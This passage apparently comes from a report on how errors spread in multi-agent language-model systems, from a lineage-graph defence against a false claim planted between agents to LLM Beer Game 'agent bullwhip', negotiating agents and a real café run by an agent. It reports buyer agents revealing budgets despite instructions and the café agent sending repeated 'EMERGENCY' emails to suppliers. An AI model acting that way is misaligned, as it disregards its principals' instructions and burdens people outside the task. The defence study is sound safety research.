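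The other weakness is that errors become harder to undo as work accumulates around them, which the paper calls "consensus inertia". The evidence for this is weaker. Interventions at the second, fourth and sixth steps of a MetaGPT-style workflow came after an average of 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of contaminated output. That count rises almost by definition when the intervention comes later, and it doesn't show whether later corrections failed more often. The idea is still plausible, since the misread order also became harder to correct with each handoff.

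### A defence that checks each claim on its way

Xie and colleagues built a defence that inspects the messages between agents without changing how the agents are connected. A program intercepts each message, splits it into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. This record, called a lineage graph, also stores where each claim came from and which other claims support or contradict it.

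The program lets a claim through if it follows from confirmed claims. If a claim contradicts them, the program holds back the message and returns the claim to its sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the program deletes the claim and sends the rest of the message.

Many claims are new, so the record neither supports nor contradicts them. The defence has three settings for these. The fast setting labels them as unverified and passes them on. The balanced setting checks them against outside evidence only if they come from an influential agent, such as a supervisor, and the strict setting checks them all. In the table, a run counts as protected if the planted claim is absent from the final result, and the costs are averages over runs that also produced a usable result.

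| Setting | Protected runs | Protected and usable | Tokens per usable run | Seconds per usable run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
| Fast | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |

In a separate test without any defence, the planted claim stayed out of the final result in only 2 per cent of runs, and each run took about 7,400 tokens and 41 seconds. The strict setting therefore uses roughly eight times as many tokens and takes roughly five times as long as no defence. The fast setting gives most of the protection with far fewer tokens and in much less time. These figures are averages over three frameworks and three wordings of the false claim, but in LangGraph the fast setting protected only 58 per cent of runs against a claim that looked official.

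The researchers also removed parts of the defence to see which mattered. When the program could detect bad claims but not hold them back, only 3 per cent of runs stayed clean, barely better than with no defence. The checks still used a great deal of computing. A company that installs a monitor but still lets flagged messages through can expect little benefit during the run.

Two rival defences, by contrast, usually blocked the planted claim but often made the work unusable. One screened whole messages and kept the claim out of 79 per cent of final results, but the work was both clean and usable in only 11 per cent of runs. The other restricted which agent could act next, and its figures were 76 and 16 per cent. The lineage defence may have done so much better because it removes one claim from a message and leaves the next agent something to work with.

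According to the growth condition, even this defence only slows an error. In the AutoGen team, the fast setting cut the pass-on rate β from 0.26 to 0.05, but the fitted recovery rate δ was now zero. Because βρ was 0.15, still greater than δ, the claim would keep growing by about 15 per cent a round. Only 17 per cent of the agents had adopted it when the runs ended, but more might do so if the team kept talking for much longer.

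The lineage record would help the parts maker less than these figures suggest. A first order for 12,000 levers doesn't contradict any confirmed claim, so the fast setting would label it unverified and pass it on. The strict setting would catch it only if the outside evidence included the salesperson's email. Xie and colleagues gave their checker a knowledge base they had built, but most companies would first have to decide which of their records are reliable enough to use.

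### Does it help to put one agent in charge?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared arrangements of agents on a larger scale. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, from financial analysis to software repair. A single agent served as the baseline. The teams came in four kinds:

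- Independent agents work in parallel without communicating, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them.
- Agents with a central coordinator receive their work from it and report back to it.
- In a decentralised team, all the agents exchange messages and try to reach agreement.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator but also lets the other agents contact one another.

The paper reports error amplification factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents with a coordinator. These factors cannot mean 17 times and four times as many wrong answers, because single agents already failed 53 per cent of the tasks, and even twice that rate would exceed 100 per cent.

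Kim and colleagues define two different factors. The task-level factor is a team's failure rate divided by that of a single agent. The trace-level factor, which gives the 17.2 and the 4.4, measures how much extra computational work arises from failures of coordination. They estimate it from the tokens in the record, or trace, of each run. They put the task-level factor at only about 1.1 to 1.3, and the average success rates that they report imply even slightly lower values:

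| Arrangement | Average success | Failures relative to a single agent | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Central coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Independent agents failed about 18 per cent more often than a single agent, and the other arrangements made almost no difference on average. The trace-level factor didn't help predict success once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams. It is also hard to interpret, because independent agents have the highest value but, by the researchers' own classification, no coordination failures. The 17.2 figure also isn't direct evidence about a chain like the parts maker's, because independent agents never receive one another's work.

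The averages combine tasks with very different results. In financial analysis, where agents can study revenue, costs and market news separately, adding a central coordinator raised success from 35 to 63 per cent. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, a single agent succeeded 57 per cent of the time, while every kind of team succeeded only 17 to 35 per cent of the time.

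Kim and colleagues give the example of crafting a wall. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the material and made the wall. In a coordinated team, one agent handled the recipe, a second checked an inventory that all the agents could see, and a third did the crafting, so two of the three agents added messages but no useful work. All arrangements had the same total token budget, so every message left fewer tokens for the task.

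Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues consider this their most robust finding, although the statistical evidence was weaker when they accounted for having only six sets of tasks. If this holds for ordering systems, a company whose single agent already handles most orders correctly would gain little from splitting the work among several agents.

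A coordinator reduced some kinds of error. Single agents left out needed information at a rate of 16 to 25 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for coordinated teams. The rate of accumulated numerical errors larger than 5 per cent was 21 to 24 per cent for single agents and 18 per cent for coordinated teams. It rose to 26 per cent in hybrid teams because rounding errors passed from agent to agent.

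These benefits fit with what Xie and colleagues found about supervisors. A coordinator sees every worker's output first and can stop a bad one, but nobody is in a position to do the same for the coordinator. A company that relies on one therefore needs to check the coordinator's output most carefully, as the balanced setting of the lineage defence does.

### Do more capable models correct each other less?

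In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that stronger models repair fewer errors, because a more capable model writes more persuasive reasons for its decision and later agents are then more likely to defer to it. Interaction topology is their term for which agents see which outputs, in what order, and how the outputs combine.

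The evidence comes from 5,760 invented credit applications. Four agents, acting as regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate, considered each application in turn, and the last one decided. All four used the same underlying model. With small models, the agents agreed about 90 per cent of the time and corrected about 20 per cent of errors. With models of 70 billion parameters or more, they agreed more than 99.9 per cent of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1 per cent of errors.

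Near-total agreement does not prove deference, because four copies of an accurate model would also agree if each judged the application alone. The low correction rate is more worrying, but copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. A later agent that repeats an error might have made it even without seeing the earlier agent's output.

Jamshidi and colleagues ended their three-model chains with LLaMA-3-70B, a close relative of one of the large models that Bajaj and colleagues used. At the final handoff, it corrected 39 per cent of the tracked claims. The tasks and measures differ too much for a direct comparison, but model size alone can hardly explain a gap this wide. The more likely reasons are that LLaMA was revising the work of two other models, whose errors it didn't necessarily share, and that it could rewrite a text instead of only approving or declining it.

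The effect of the agents' order is also less clear than claimed. Bajaj and colleagues ran the four roles in all 24 possible orders. Approval rates were lowest when the risk manager went first and highest when the data scientist did, which supports their view that the first opinion frames the rest. They write that this effect is stronger in larger models, but both sets of figures they give show it to be weaker. In one place, the spread between orders is 59 percentage points for small models and a little over 21 for large ones. Elsewhere in the same section, it is about 28 and 14.

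When the agents voted separately and another agent judged the votes, the order no longer mattered. The small model then approved about 98 per cent of all applications, including 95 per cent of those from people with poor credit. The large model distinguished between applicants better, approving 75 per cent of those with poor credit and 90 per cent of those with good credit.

These tests used older open models, so the results may not carry over to current systems. In a partial counterexample from Cheng and colleagues, a wrong solution misled the thinking models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro far less than it misled a small model. The position paper doesn't establish that stronger models generally make the problem worse, but it does give a company good reason not to count on a stronger model to repair errors, and to test agents in the order in which they will work.

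One of its smaller findings was that when an earlier agent described a risk as "slightly elevated but acceptable", later risk managers often took the phrase as a warning, and refusals rose by 23 per cent compared with neutral wording of the same data. In the substation example, the later agent did the opposite and read too much reassurance into the word "stable". In both cases, the earlier agent passed on correct facts.

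### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because their later agents had different information to check claims against. In the chains of Jamshidi and colleagues, every model saw the original prompt and had learned a good deal about the subject in training, so it had an independent reason to doubt a false statement about photosynthesis. The notice that Xie and colleagues planted was much harder to question, because a model could not know from its training whether a particular company had changed its data source. The parts maker's buying agent is in the same position when it receives a requirement for 11,700 blanks. If the handoff also included the salesperson's email, the agent would at least have a chance of noticing the difference.

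Agents don't always correct earlier errors, even when they can see the evidence. The credit agents could all see the application, yet the large models almost never corrected an earlier decision. A company that forwards the original documents would still need to make sure the later agent uses them, for example by having it extract the quantity from the email before it sees the earlier agent's figure. Cheng and colleagues' results also favour this order.

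It also matters whether an error was accidental or planted by a researcher. When a model makes a random slip, a different model will probably write something else, and the disagreement gives a later agent a reason to check. A planted error stays the same from run to run, and the researcher can choose one that looks plausible. Planted errors are therefore useful for testing the worst case, but they can't show how often errors spread in ordinary use. Tests with natural errors can miss the worst case, because an average over many small slips may not reflect the rare one that every agent finds convincing. Still, even planted errors often die out, as the plainly worded claims did.

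Some of the disagreement comes from how studies score errors. Suppose a summary of the brake-lever order contains ten claims, four of them wrong: the quantity, the customer's address, the colour and the name of a contact. A later agent corrects the last three but leaves the quantity at 12,000. An average over claims, like the hallucination score, would show strong attenuation, because the share of wrong claims has fallen from 40 to 10 per cent. A researcher who followed only the quantity, as Xie and colleagues followed their planted claim, would find that every agent had adopted the error. Kim and colleagues' task-level measure would count the order as a failure.

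All three descriptions would be accurate, but the forge would still cut metal for 11,700 blanks. A company should therefore measure its repair rate separately for the few details that are expensive to get wrong, such as quantities, dates and suppliers. It should count a deleted detail as a loss, not a correction.

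## What happens when agents place the orders in a supply chain?

An order can do harm even if it contains no false information, unlike the misread quantities and false notices in the previous sections. If a buying agent orders a third more than its company needs, to guard against a shortage, no email or spreadsheet contradicts the number. The supplier's agent sees only a larger order, so it may assume demand is rising and add a margin of its own. Researchers have long studied this problem by watching people play a simulation called the Beer Game, and they now run it with language models as the players.

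### The Beer Game and the bullwhip effect

Four players run a beer supply chain as its retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Every week, each player ships what the next tier downstream has ordered, as far as stock allows. Each then decides how many cases to order from the next tier upstream or, at the factory, how many to produce. In the version described here, an order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the beer arrives two weeks after the supplier ships it. Each week, a player pays $0.50 for every case in stock and $1 for every case owed but not yet shipped. The players want to keep the whole chain's cost low, but they can't talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that.

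Demand changes only once, but orders further up the chain usually swing wildly. This is called the bullwhip effect, and it can happen even if every player follows a sensible rule. Suppose each player wants enough stock, including incoming deliveries, to cover three weeks of orders, and assumes that weekly orders will stay at their latest level. When demand rises from four cases a week to eight, the retailer's target rises from 12 cases to 24. It orders eight cases to replace what it sold and 12 more to reach the new target. The wholesaler, which used to receive orders for four cases, now receives one for 20 and applies the same rule to its own order.

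| Tier | Order it receives | New target | Order it places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 8 | 24 | 20 |
| Wholesaler | 20 | 60 | 68 |
| Distributor | 68 | 204 | 260 |
| Factory | 260 | 780 | 1,028 |

The retailer's next order falls back to eight cases, and the wholesaler, with far too much beer on its way, orders nothing. If each player were more cautious and raised its forecast by only a quarter of the change it saw, the factory's largest order would fall sharply, to about 42 cases, but that is still five times what customers buy.

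In 1997, Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang identified four causes of the bullwhip effect. The first is reading too much into the latest order. The second is batching, since a firm that orders once a month gives its supplier one busy week and three empty ones. The third is discounts, which lead buyers to stock up and then stop ordering. The fourth is rationing. When goods are scarce and a supplier fills only part of each order, buyers ask for more than they need.

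People add to the problem. John Sterman's 1989 study of the Beer Game traced poor results to players' misperceptions of feedback. Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue showed in 2006 that the effect persists in experiments that remove the usual business causes, partly because players give too little weight to beer they have ordered but not yet received, and so order it again. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) recounts that when Croson and Donohue let players see one another's stock, the swings shrank but did not disappear.

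### Agents against student teams

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) put a language model in each of the four roles to see whether agents do any better. Each week, each agent received a short text listing its stock, backlog, incoming order, last order and last delivery, and answered with the number of cases to order. By default, the agents shared no other information. The researchers compared the agents' costs with those of 12 student teams at Georgia Tech after 20 weeks, and of seven of those teams after 25 weeks.

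In the 20-week game, the best set-up cost an average of $652, about 80 per cent less than the students' average of $3,207. In this set-up, a central program told every agent the current customer demand, and each agent had a fixed budget. The model is Qwen-3 4B, a small open model with about four billion parameters, in the paper's text but Qwen2.5 3B in its results table, so it isn't certain which model produced this result.

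The students' average is also a poor benchmark, because four teams with very high costs raised it. The best agents' cost was 62 per cent below the median team's $1,735 but only 6 per cent below the best team's $695.50. GPT-5 mini, with no help from shared data or budgets, averaged $2,142, a third below the student average, but seven of the 11 teams in that average did better. The researchers left out a twelfth team, with a cost of $208,920, as an anomaly, and including it would have made the agents look far better.

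The choice of model made the largest difference. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70 per cent, and replacing Llama 3.3 70B with Llama 4 Maverick cut them by 82 per cent. Long and colleagues attribute these gains to better reasoning, but that can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, broke the basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases.

Small changes to the instructions also affected costs. When the researchers replaced the goal of minimizing total costs with the more specific goal of minimizing a weighted average of backlog and holding costs, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 44 per cent. Their table shows that costs also fell by 15 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick, but rose by 22 per cent for GPT-5 mini and by 70 per cent for the small Qwen model. The researchers nevertheless describe the effect on more advanced models as negligible. A company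 that edits one sentence of an ordering agent's instructions should therefore test the agent again.

### The same game, thirty times

An average is a poor guide to how bad a supplier's worst week might be, so Long and colleagues had each model play the 25-week game 30 times, with the same customer demand, instructions and starting position.

| Model | Mean cost | Worst run | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
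|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |

The 30 games differed only because the agents sometimes gave different answers in the same situation. GPT-5 mini's worst game cost more than twice its average, so a company that tried the system once before buying it could have seen a typical game or the worst one.

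The researchers call the underlying pattern agent bullwhip. Orders for the same week differ between repeated games, and these differences grow upstream and over time. The ordinary bullwhip effect, by contrast, is about how much orders swing from week to week within a single game.

To measure it, take the 30 orders that the distributor placed in week 15 and calculate their variance, the average squared distance from their mean. Doing this for every tier and week gives two ratios:

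Ψ = variance of a tier's orders in a given week ÷ variance of the orders of the next tier downstream in that week

Φ = variance of a tier's orders in the following week ÷ variance of its orders in this week

Differences grow upstream when Ψ is above 1, and they grow over time when Φ is above 1. The ratios multiply along the chain. If the variance triples at each step from retailer to wholesaler to distributor to factory, the factory's variance is 27 times the retailer's. Variance is in squared units, so the typical spread in cases grows by the square root of 27. If the retailer's order typically differed by one case between runs, the factory's would differ by about five.

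In the games with Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders in week 15 hardly varied between runs, while the orders of the distributor and factory varied a great deal. Within a single tier, the orders also drifted further apart between runs as the game went on. For example, if the distributor orders ten cases in one run and eight in another, a few weeks later it has two more cases in stock in the first run. Its agent then receives a different description of the situation and may well choose a different quantity again. By then, the factory has already reacted to a different order.

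This makes agent bullwhip harder to catch than the misread brake-lever order. Each order may be a plausible response to what the agent can see, so comparing the order with its inputs may reveal nothing wrong. People can detect the problem only by running the same situation several times.

### Is demand to blame, or the agents?

Outside an experiment, customer demand varies as well, so a company looking at erratic orders can't easily tell where the variation came from. Long and colleagues separate the two sources with a standard result, the law of total variance:

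total variance = variance of the average order between demand patterns + average variance between runs with the same demand pattern

Suppose the market is equally likely to be quiet or busy. Over many runs, the factory's order for a given week averages 10 cases in a quiet market and 14 in a busy one. Each average is 2 cases from the overall mean of 12, so demand contributes a variance of 4. If orders also vary between runs in the same market, with a variance of 9, the total variance is 13. Better forecasts and shared sales figures can reduce the variance from demand, but the remaining 9 comes from the agents' own decisions.

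To isolate this second part, the researchers held customer demand at four cases a week throughout every game. The orders still differed between runs, slightly at the retailer and much more at the upstream tiers and in later weeks. This is the clearest evidence in the study, because only the agents could have caused the differences.

A mathematical model in the same paper helps explain why small differences grow. Each tier follows the kind of rule described earlier. It aims to hold enough stock for θ weeks, based on a forecast that moves by a fraction λ of each change in orders. The model adds a random error with variance σ² to each tier's target. If an error makes the target five cases too high for one week, the tier orders five extra cases that week and five fewer the next. Because each error disturbs two orders, each tier's own errors add 2σ² to the variance of its orders.

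The next tier upstream then amplifies the variance it receives. The average factor is at least

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ)

With a target of three weeks' stock and a forecast that moves by a quarter of each change, Γ is about 3.1, so the variance roughly triples at each tier, as in the example above. The retailer's errors alone would have about 31 times their original variance at the factory. Because the other three tiers add their own errors, the factory's total variance is at least 45 times the retailer's.

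If firms hardly reacted to new orders, Γ would be close to 1, but the factory's variance would still be four times the retailer's because the errors of four separate agents would add up. Steadier forecasts therefore reduce the problem without removing it.

The model is highly simplified. It allows firms to place negative orders and assumes that errors at different tiers and in different weeks are unrelated. Long and colleagues do not claim that language models follow this rule. The formula explains how variation can grow, but it can't predict by how much in a particular company.

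### Asking the agent again did not help

To make the games more alike, Long and colleagues asked each agent for 10 and then 100 answers for every order and used the most common one. Neither version worked, and using the median answer gave similar results.

Voting worked in the Tower of Hanoi experiment because the wrong answers usually differed from one another. In the Beer Game, however, the agents lack a stable ordering policy and repeat the same mistakes, such as overreacting to a backlog or ignoring beer already on its way, according to Long and colleagues.

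Repeated mistakes explain why the costs stayed high, but they don't fully explain why the costs varied between games. If a vote among 100 answers always produced the same bad order in the same situation, all the games would be equally bad. The result of the vote must have varied too, perhaps because several quantities were almost equally popular. The supply chain could then have amplified the remaining differences.

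### Training the agents

Changing how the model decides had a much larger effect. Long and colleagues trained Qwen-3 4B by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's parameters to make its better decisions more likely. The model played groups of simulated games with random demand. Training compared the cost that followed each decision with the average for the same tier and week in the other games, and reinforced the decisions that led to lower costs.

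All four tiers used the same model during training, so what happened at the factory also changed how the model behaved as a retailer. After training, each tier ran its own copy and saw only its own stock and orders. In 30 runs of the standard 25-week game, the mean cost fell from $1,585 to $952 and the highest cost fell from $2,847 to $1,353.

The researchers also trained a separate model for each tier, using only that tier's costs. This did worse than no training. One possible reason is that a firm can lower its own costs at its neighbours' expense. For example, a retailer that over-orders to avoid any backlog leaves its suppliers to deal with the swings in orders.

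Long and colleagues take the result as evidence that training needs cost information from the whole chain. But their best-performing version judged each decision by the later costs of the agent that made it, not by the chain's total. In that version, all four tiers shared one model, which learned from all of them. The separate models each learned from only one tier, so pooling experience may matter more than rewarding agents for the total cost. An experiment that changed one of these features at a time could settle the question.

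### Two different spending caps

A company that can't retrain its model can limit how much its agents spend. The study tested two such limits and got very different results.

In the 20-week game, giving each agent a fixed budget cut costs by 41 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick, 39 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 25 per cent for GPT-5 mini, but by only 3 per cent for the small Qwen model. In the 25-week game, the researchers instead capped total spending at twice total customer demand, which cut Qwen-3 4B's mean cost by 22 per cent and the cost of its worst run by 45 per cent.

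The Qwen model had little room for improvement in the shorter game, where it already averaged $728 without a cap. Five more weeks gave the differences more time to build up, so a cap could prevent more damage. The results for the longer game can be put side by side:

| Qwen-3 4B, 25 weeks | Mean cost | Worst of 30 runs | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
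| Spending cap | about $1,240 | about $1,570 | 12% |
| Training on pooled experience | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

The cap reduced variation between runs, relative to the mean, as much as training did, but training also lowered the average cost. Adding the cap to the trained model brought only a small gain.

The researchers could set the second cap well because they knew total demand before the game began. A real company would have to estimate demand. If the estimate were too low, the cap would block necessary orders when sales rose, and if it were too high, the cap would do little to limit excess orders.

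### When more information makes things worse

Sharing information is the traditional remedy for the bullwhip effect, and it helped the agents when only a little was shared. Telling every tier the current customer demand cut costs by 7 to 38 per cent for all four models tested.

Adding a five-week history and an analysis of how much demand varied cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69 per cent, but the more advanced models did worse with these additions than with the current figure alone. Information about stock and incoming deliveries helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse, although stock information had helped Croson and Donohue's human players. Long and colleagues suggest that the extra data distracted the agents.

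The form of the information agents share may matter as much as the amount. In *Ripple Effect Protocol* (2025), agents that sent one another their orders and a written explanation still overreacted and underreacted for more than ten rounds after demand doubled. When they instead shared "sensitivities", which describe how an agent's decision would change if its circumstances changed, orders settled within three or four rounds and the chain's total cost fell from $7,300 to $4,251. A message such as "we will halve this order if sales fall next week" is more useful to a supplier than a long justification of the current quantity.

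### Would a simple formula do better?

Long and colleagues compared their agents with students, but many companies could instead use an ordering formula, which always gives the same answer in the same situation. *InvAgent* (Quan and Liu, 2024) compared GPT-4 with such formulas in a similar four-tier chain, using five patterns of demand over 12 rounds. One formula ordered enough to reach a fixed stock level, and another adjusted the level to recent sales. The paper also tested two systems that had learned to order through reinforcement learning.

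GPT-4 did best in only one of the five cases, when demand varied randomly between zero and four units. One of the trained systems did best in the other four. GPT-4 beat both formulas in three cases, but did worse than one of them when demand was seasonal or varied more widely. With seasonal demand, the fixed-level formula lost 274, compared with 421 for the better of two GPT-4 versions. Quan and Liu averaged GPT-4's results over only five games each, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

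They also wrote advice for the agents, including a warning about the bullwhip effect. The advice improved results when demand was seasonal but worsened them in the other four cases. Knowing about the effect, or at least being able to describe it, evidently isn't enough to avoid it.

*AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap between easy and difficult ordering problems. The researchers first tested models on a problem with a single selling period. A newsagent who pays $1 for a paper and sells it for $4 should order enough to meet demand on three days out of four, because a missed sale costs three times as much as an unsold paper. People tend to order too close to average demand. GPT-4.1 and a Gemini 2.5 model largely avoided this bias, but the researchers found their performance on the bullwhip effect disappointing. Good performance on a single order is therefore poor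 evidence that an agent can manage a chain of orders.

An agent's attitude to risk also affects how much it amplifies orders. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, gave agents in a version of the Beer Game different priorities. Agents that put avoiding shortages first amplified orders the most. Those that balanced shortages against surplus stock amplified them the least, and those that kept stock low and accepted shortages fell in between. A manager who tells an agent never to run out of parts may therefore cause problems for the company's suppliers by making its orders swing more.

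A company can also combine a language model with a formula. In one method tested in *gym-invmgmt* (2026), the model sets a strategy for the whole simulation and a conventional program calculates the orders. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026), models write the ordering rule itself. Once the strategy or rule is in place, the same situation should produce the same order, which removes the weekly randomness behind agent bullwhip. A bad rule would still lead to bad orders, but an engineer could test it on past data before using it.

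### Agents that negotiate with suppliers

A buyer and a seller have to agree on a price before an order can be placed. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between a buyer agent and a seller agent, which had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Both agents were told that a unit cost $30 to make and sold for $60 at retail, but only the buyer was told whether demand was likely to be high or low.

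The agents had instructions to reject any deal that would lose money. In the main experiment, each of nine models negotiated with a copy of itself. The three weakest models still accepted a deal that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle three and none for the three strongest. GPT-4o mini had the highest rate, at 36.2 per cent.

Most of the losses fell on buyers who agreed to pay more than they could expect to earn. Expected revenue is easy to overestimate. Suppose demand is normally distributed around 80 units with a standard deviation of 10. A buyer that orders 80 units might multiply 80 by $60, expect $4,800 in revenue and accept a price of $4,700. But demand will sometimes fall short of 80, and the buyer can't sell more than 80 when it is higher. Expected revenue is therefore only about $4,560, and the buyer loses about $140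 on average. A program could calculate this before the buyer signs.

A poor deal is harder to detect when it still makes a profit. When copies of the same model negotiated with each other, the buyer received on average 40 per cent of the joint gain with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models. When leading models from different providers negotiated with each other, Qwen3-Max received only 27 per cent of the gain as a seller. Each of these contracts could pass a check for losses, so a supplier using such an agent might give away much of its profit on thousands of orders before anyone compared the results.

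Liang and Xu deliberately left out the approval rules, cost databases and human sign-offs that surround commercial systems, so their figures describe the models' behavior rather than the rate of bad contracts in business. In consumer purchases, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that buyer agents sometimes paid more than the listed price, revealed their budgets despite being told not to unless necessary, or kept haggling after the seller had made a final offer.

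### How much of this applies to real supply chains?

The Beer Game has one product and one firm at each tier, whereas the parts maker would normally sell many products to several bicycle makers. If those customers' agents made unrelated errors, one order that was too large might partly offset another that was too small. But if all the customers used the same model and it overreacted in the same way, their errors would add up. We can't tell from a single chain which is more likely, so agent bullwhip could be milder or more severe in a real network.

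The game also assumes that customers wait for late deliveries. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) notes that unmet demand is usually lost in practice. A shop that loses a sale has no backlog to clear, which removes one reason for a sudden large order, but its records then understate demand.

Students are a reasonable substitute for managers in this game, since earlier studies that Long and colleagues cite found comparable results for the two groups. They are a less useful substitute for a purchasing department, which has software and sales history and can phone its suppliers, so the 80 per cent saving can't be used to predict what a company would save.

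The models were also small or already dated by late 2026, and costs varied so much between models that the exact figures probably won't hold for newer systems. The constant-demand test is more likely to remain relevant, because any agent that sometimes gives different answers in the same situation can introduce variation, though training can make it much smaller. A company can check its own agents by replaying last year's orders 30 times without sending anything to suppliers, then comparing the purchase orders the agents produce.

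The most effective remedy, training one model on the experience of all four tiers, may be the hardest to introduce. Long and colleagues could do it because they controlled the whole simulation, but in a real chain the tiers belong to separate companies. Jannelli, Schöpf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Agentic LLMs in the Supply Chain* that such companies have their own goals, see only part of the chain and deal mainly with their immediate neighbours. Earlier kinds of software agent were not widely adopted, partly because every company involved had to agree on how they would communicate. Training in a simulator would avoid sharing real cost records, but the companies would still have to agree to use the resulting model.

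A company can impose a spending cap on its own agents without such an agreement, though the cap mainly limits the orders they send upstream. The parts maker's cap would protect the forge from an excessive order for blanks, but it would not stop a bicycle maker's agent from ordering 12,000 brake levers that nobody wants.

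## What has gone wrong in working businesses, and who bears the loss?

When a simulated factory orders a thousand too many cases of beer, nobody loses money. But several businesses have now let language models handle real stock and real money. The recorded mistakes are mostly small, and some are funny, but they show how one company's wrong order becomes another company's problem.

### How much do agents do on their own?

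An AI system used in purchasing might only count stock, suggest orders, prepare orders for a person to approve, or send orders itself. An error can reach a supplier unseen only if the system sends orders itself, so it matters which of these a company means when it says that AI "manages" its purchasing.

The coffee chain Starbucks used software that only counted. In a shop at the offices of the AI company Anthropic, an agent chose products and compared suppliers, but a person had to make each purchase. Andon Labs, a startup that tests agents by giving them real businesses to run, delegates the most to them. According to Fortune (2026), a lead agent in its shops and cafés directs other agents that handle procurement, customer messages and logistics. People still do the physical work, but the agents are supposed to make all the decisions.

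These examples are too few and too unusual to show how many ordinary companies let agents order, negotiate or reroute goods without approval. But they show that agents can already place orders without supervision, and that wholesalers will accept those orders.

### The café that ordered 6,000 napkins

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 and put Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini model, in charge of almost everything except making the coffee. *The barista is human* (Brooks, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes how the agent arranged electricity and internet contracts, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for a tiny café. On some days it bought far too much bread, and on others it missed the bakeries' deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

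Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told Brooks that the likely cause was the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. Once the record of an earlier order no longer fits in the window, the model has no sign that the order exists. Human players of the Beer Game similarly failed to account for beer already on its way. Showing the agent a list of open orders before every purchase should prevent much of this.

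It wouldn't prevent all of it. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' own account, in which the agent ordered 120 eggs for a café that has no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches because fresh ones spoiled too fast. Neither mistake has much to do with forgotten orders. The agent was buying for a kitchen it had never seen, and the supplier had no reason to question an order for eggs.

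After a mistake, the agent often sent suppliers several emails with the subject line "EMERGENCY", asking them to cancel or change the order. Willison objects that this takes time from people who never agreed to the experiment, and wants a person to approve any outgoing action that affects others. Each email takes a supplier only a few minutes, but the café's accounts don't include that time.

The evidence for these errors is good, since the company published some of them itself and Brooks interviewed named staff. But it is less useful for tracing a cascade, because both accounts treat Mona as a single agent. We can't tell whether a wrong order began with a lead agent or a purchasing agent, or whether another agent had a chance to stop it.

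Opinions also differ on how well the café did. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* credits the agent with negotiating supplier contracts and managing purchases from the first day. Brooks reported sales of more than $5,700 by 11 May, but less than $5,000 remained of a budget of over $21,000. Much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs, so we can learn little about the quality of the ordering from the headline or the bank balance. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports a similar surplus of stock at the company's San Francisco shop.

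### When the stock count is wrong

Errors can enter an order before any agent places it. In September 2025, Starbucks gave its North American stores a tool that counted milk, syrup and other drinks supplies with a tablet's cameras and depth sensors, then withdrew it about nine months later. The tool often confused similar types of milk or missed them altogether, according to Reuters reporting summarised in Engadget's *Starbucks abandons its AI inventory tool after only nine months*. Maruccia, in *Starbucks tried using AI to count syrup bottles*, describes it missing a bottle of peppermint syrup while counting others on the same shelf.

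The withdrawal is well documented, because Reuters saw an internal newsletter and Starbucks confirmed the decision. It is less clear how often the tool miscounted. The company told Reuters it wanted to standardise how its coffeehouses count stock.

This was a counting tool, not an agent, but an agent that ordered from its counts would have bought the wrong stock. If the tool missed a bottle of syrup, the agent would have bought syrup the store already had. If it mistook oat milk for whole milk, the agent would have ordered too much oat milk and too little whole milk.

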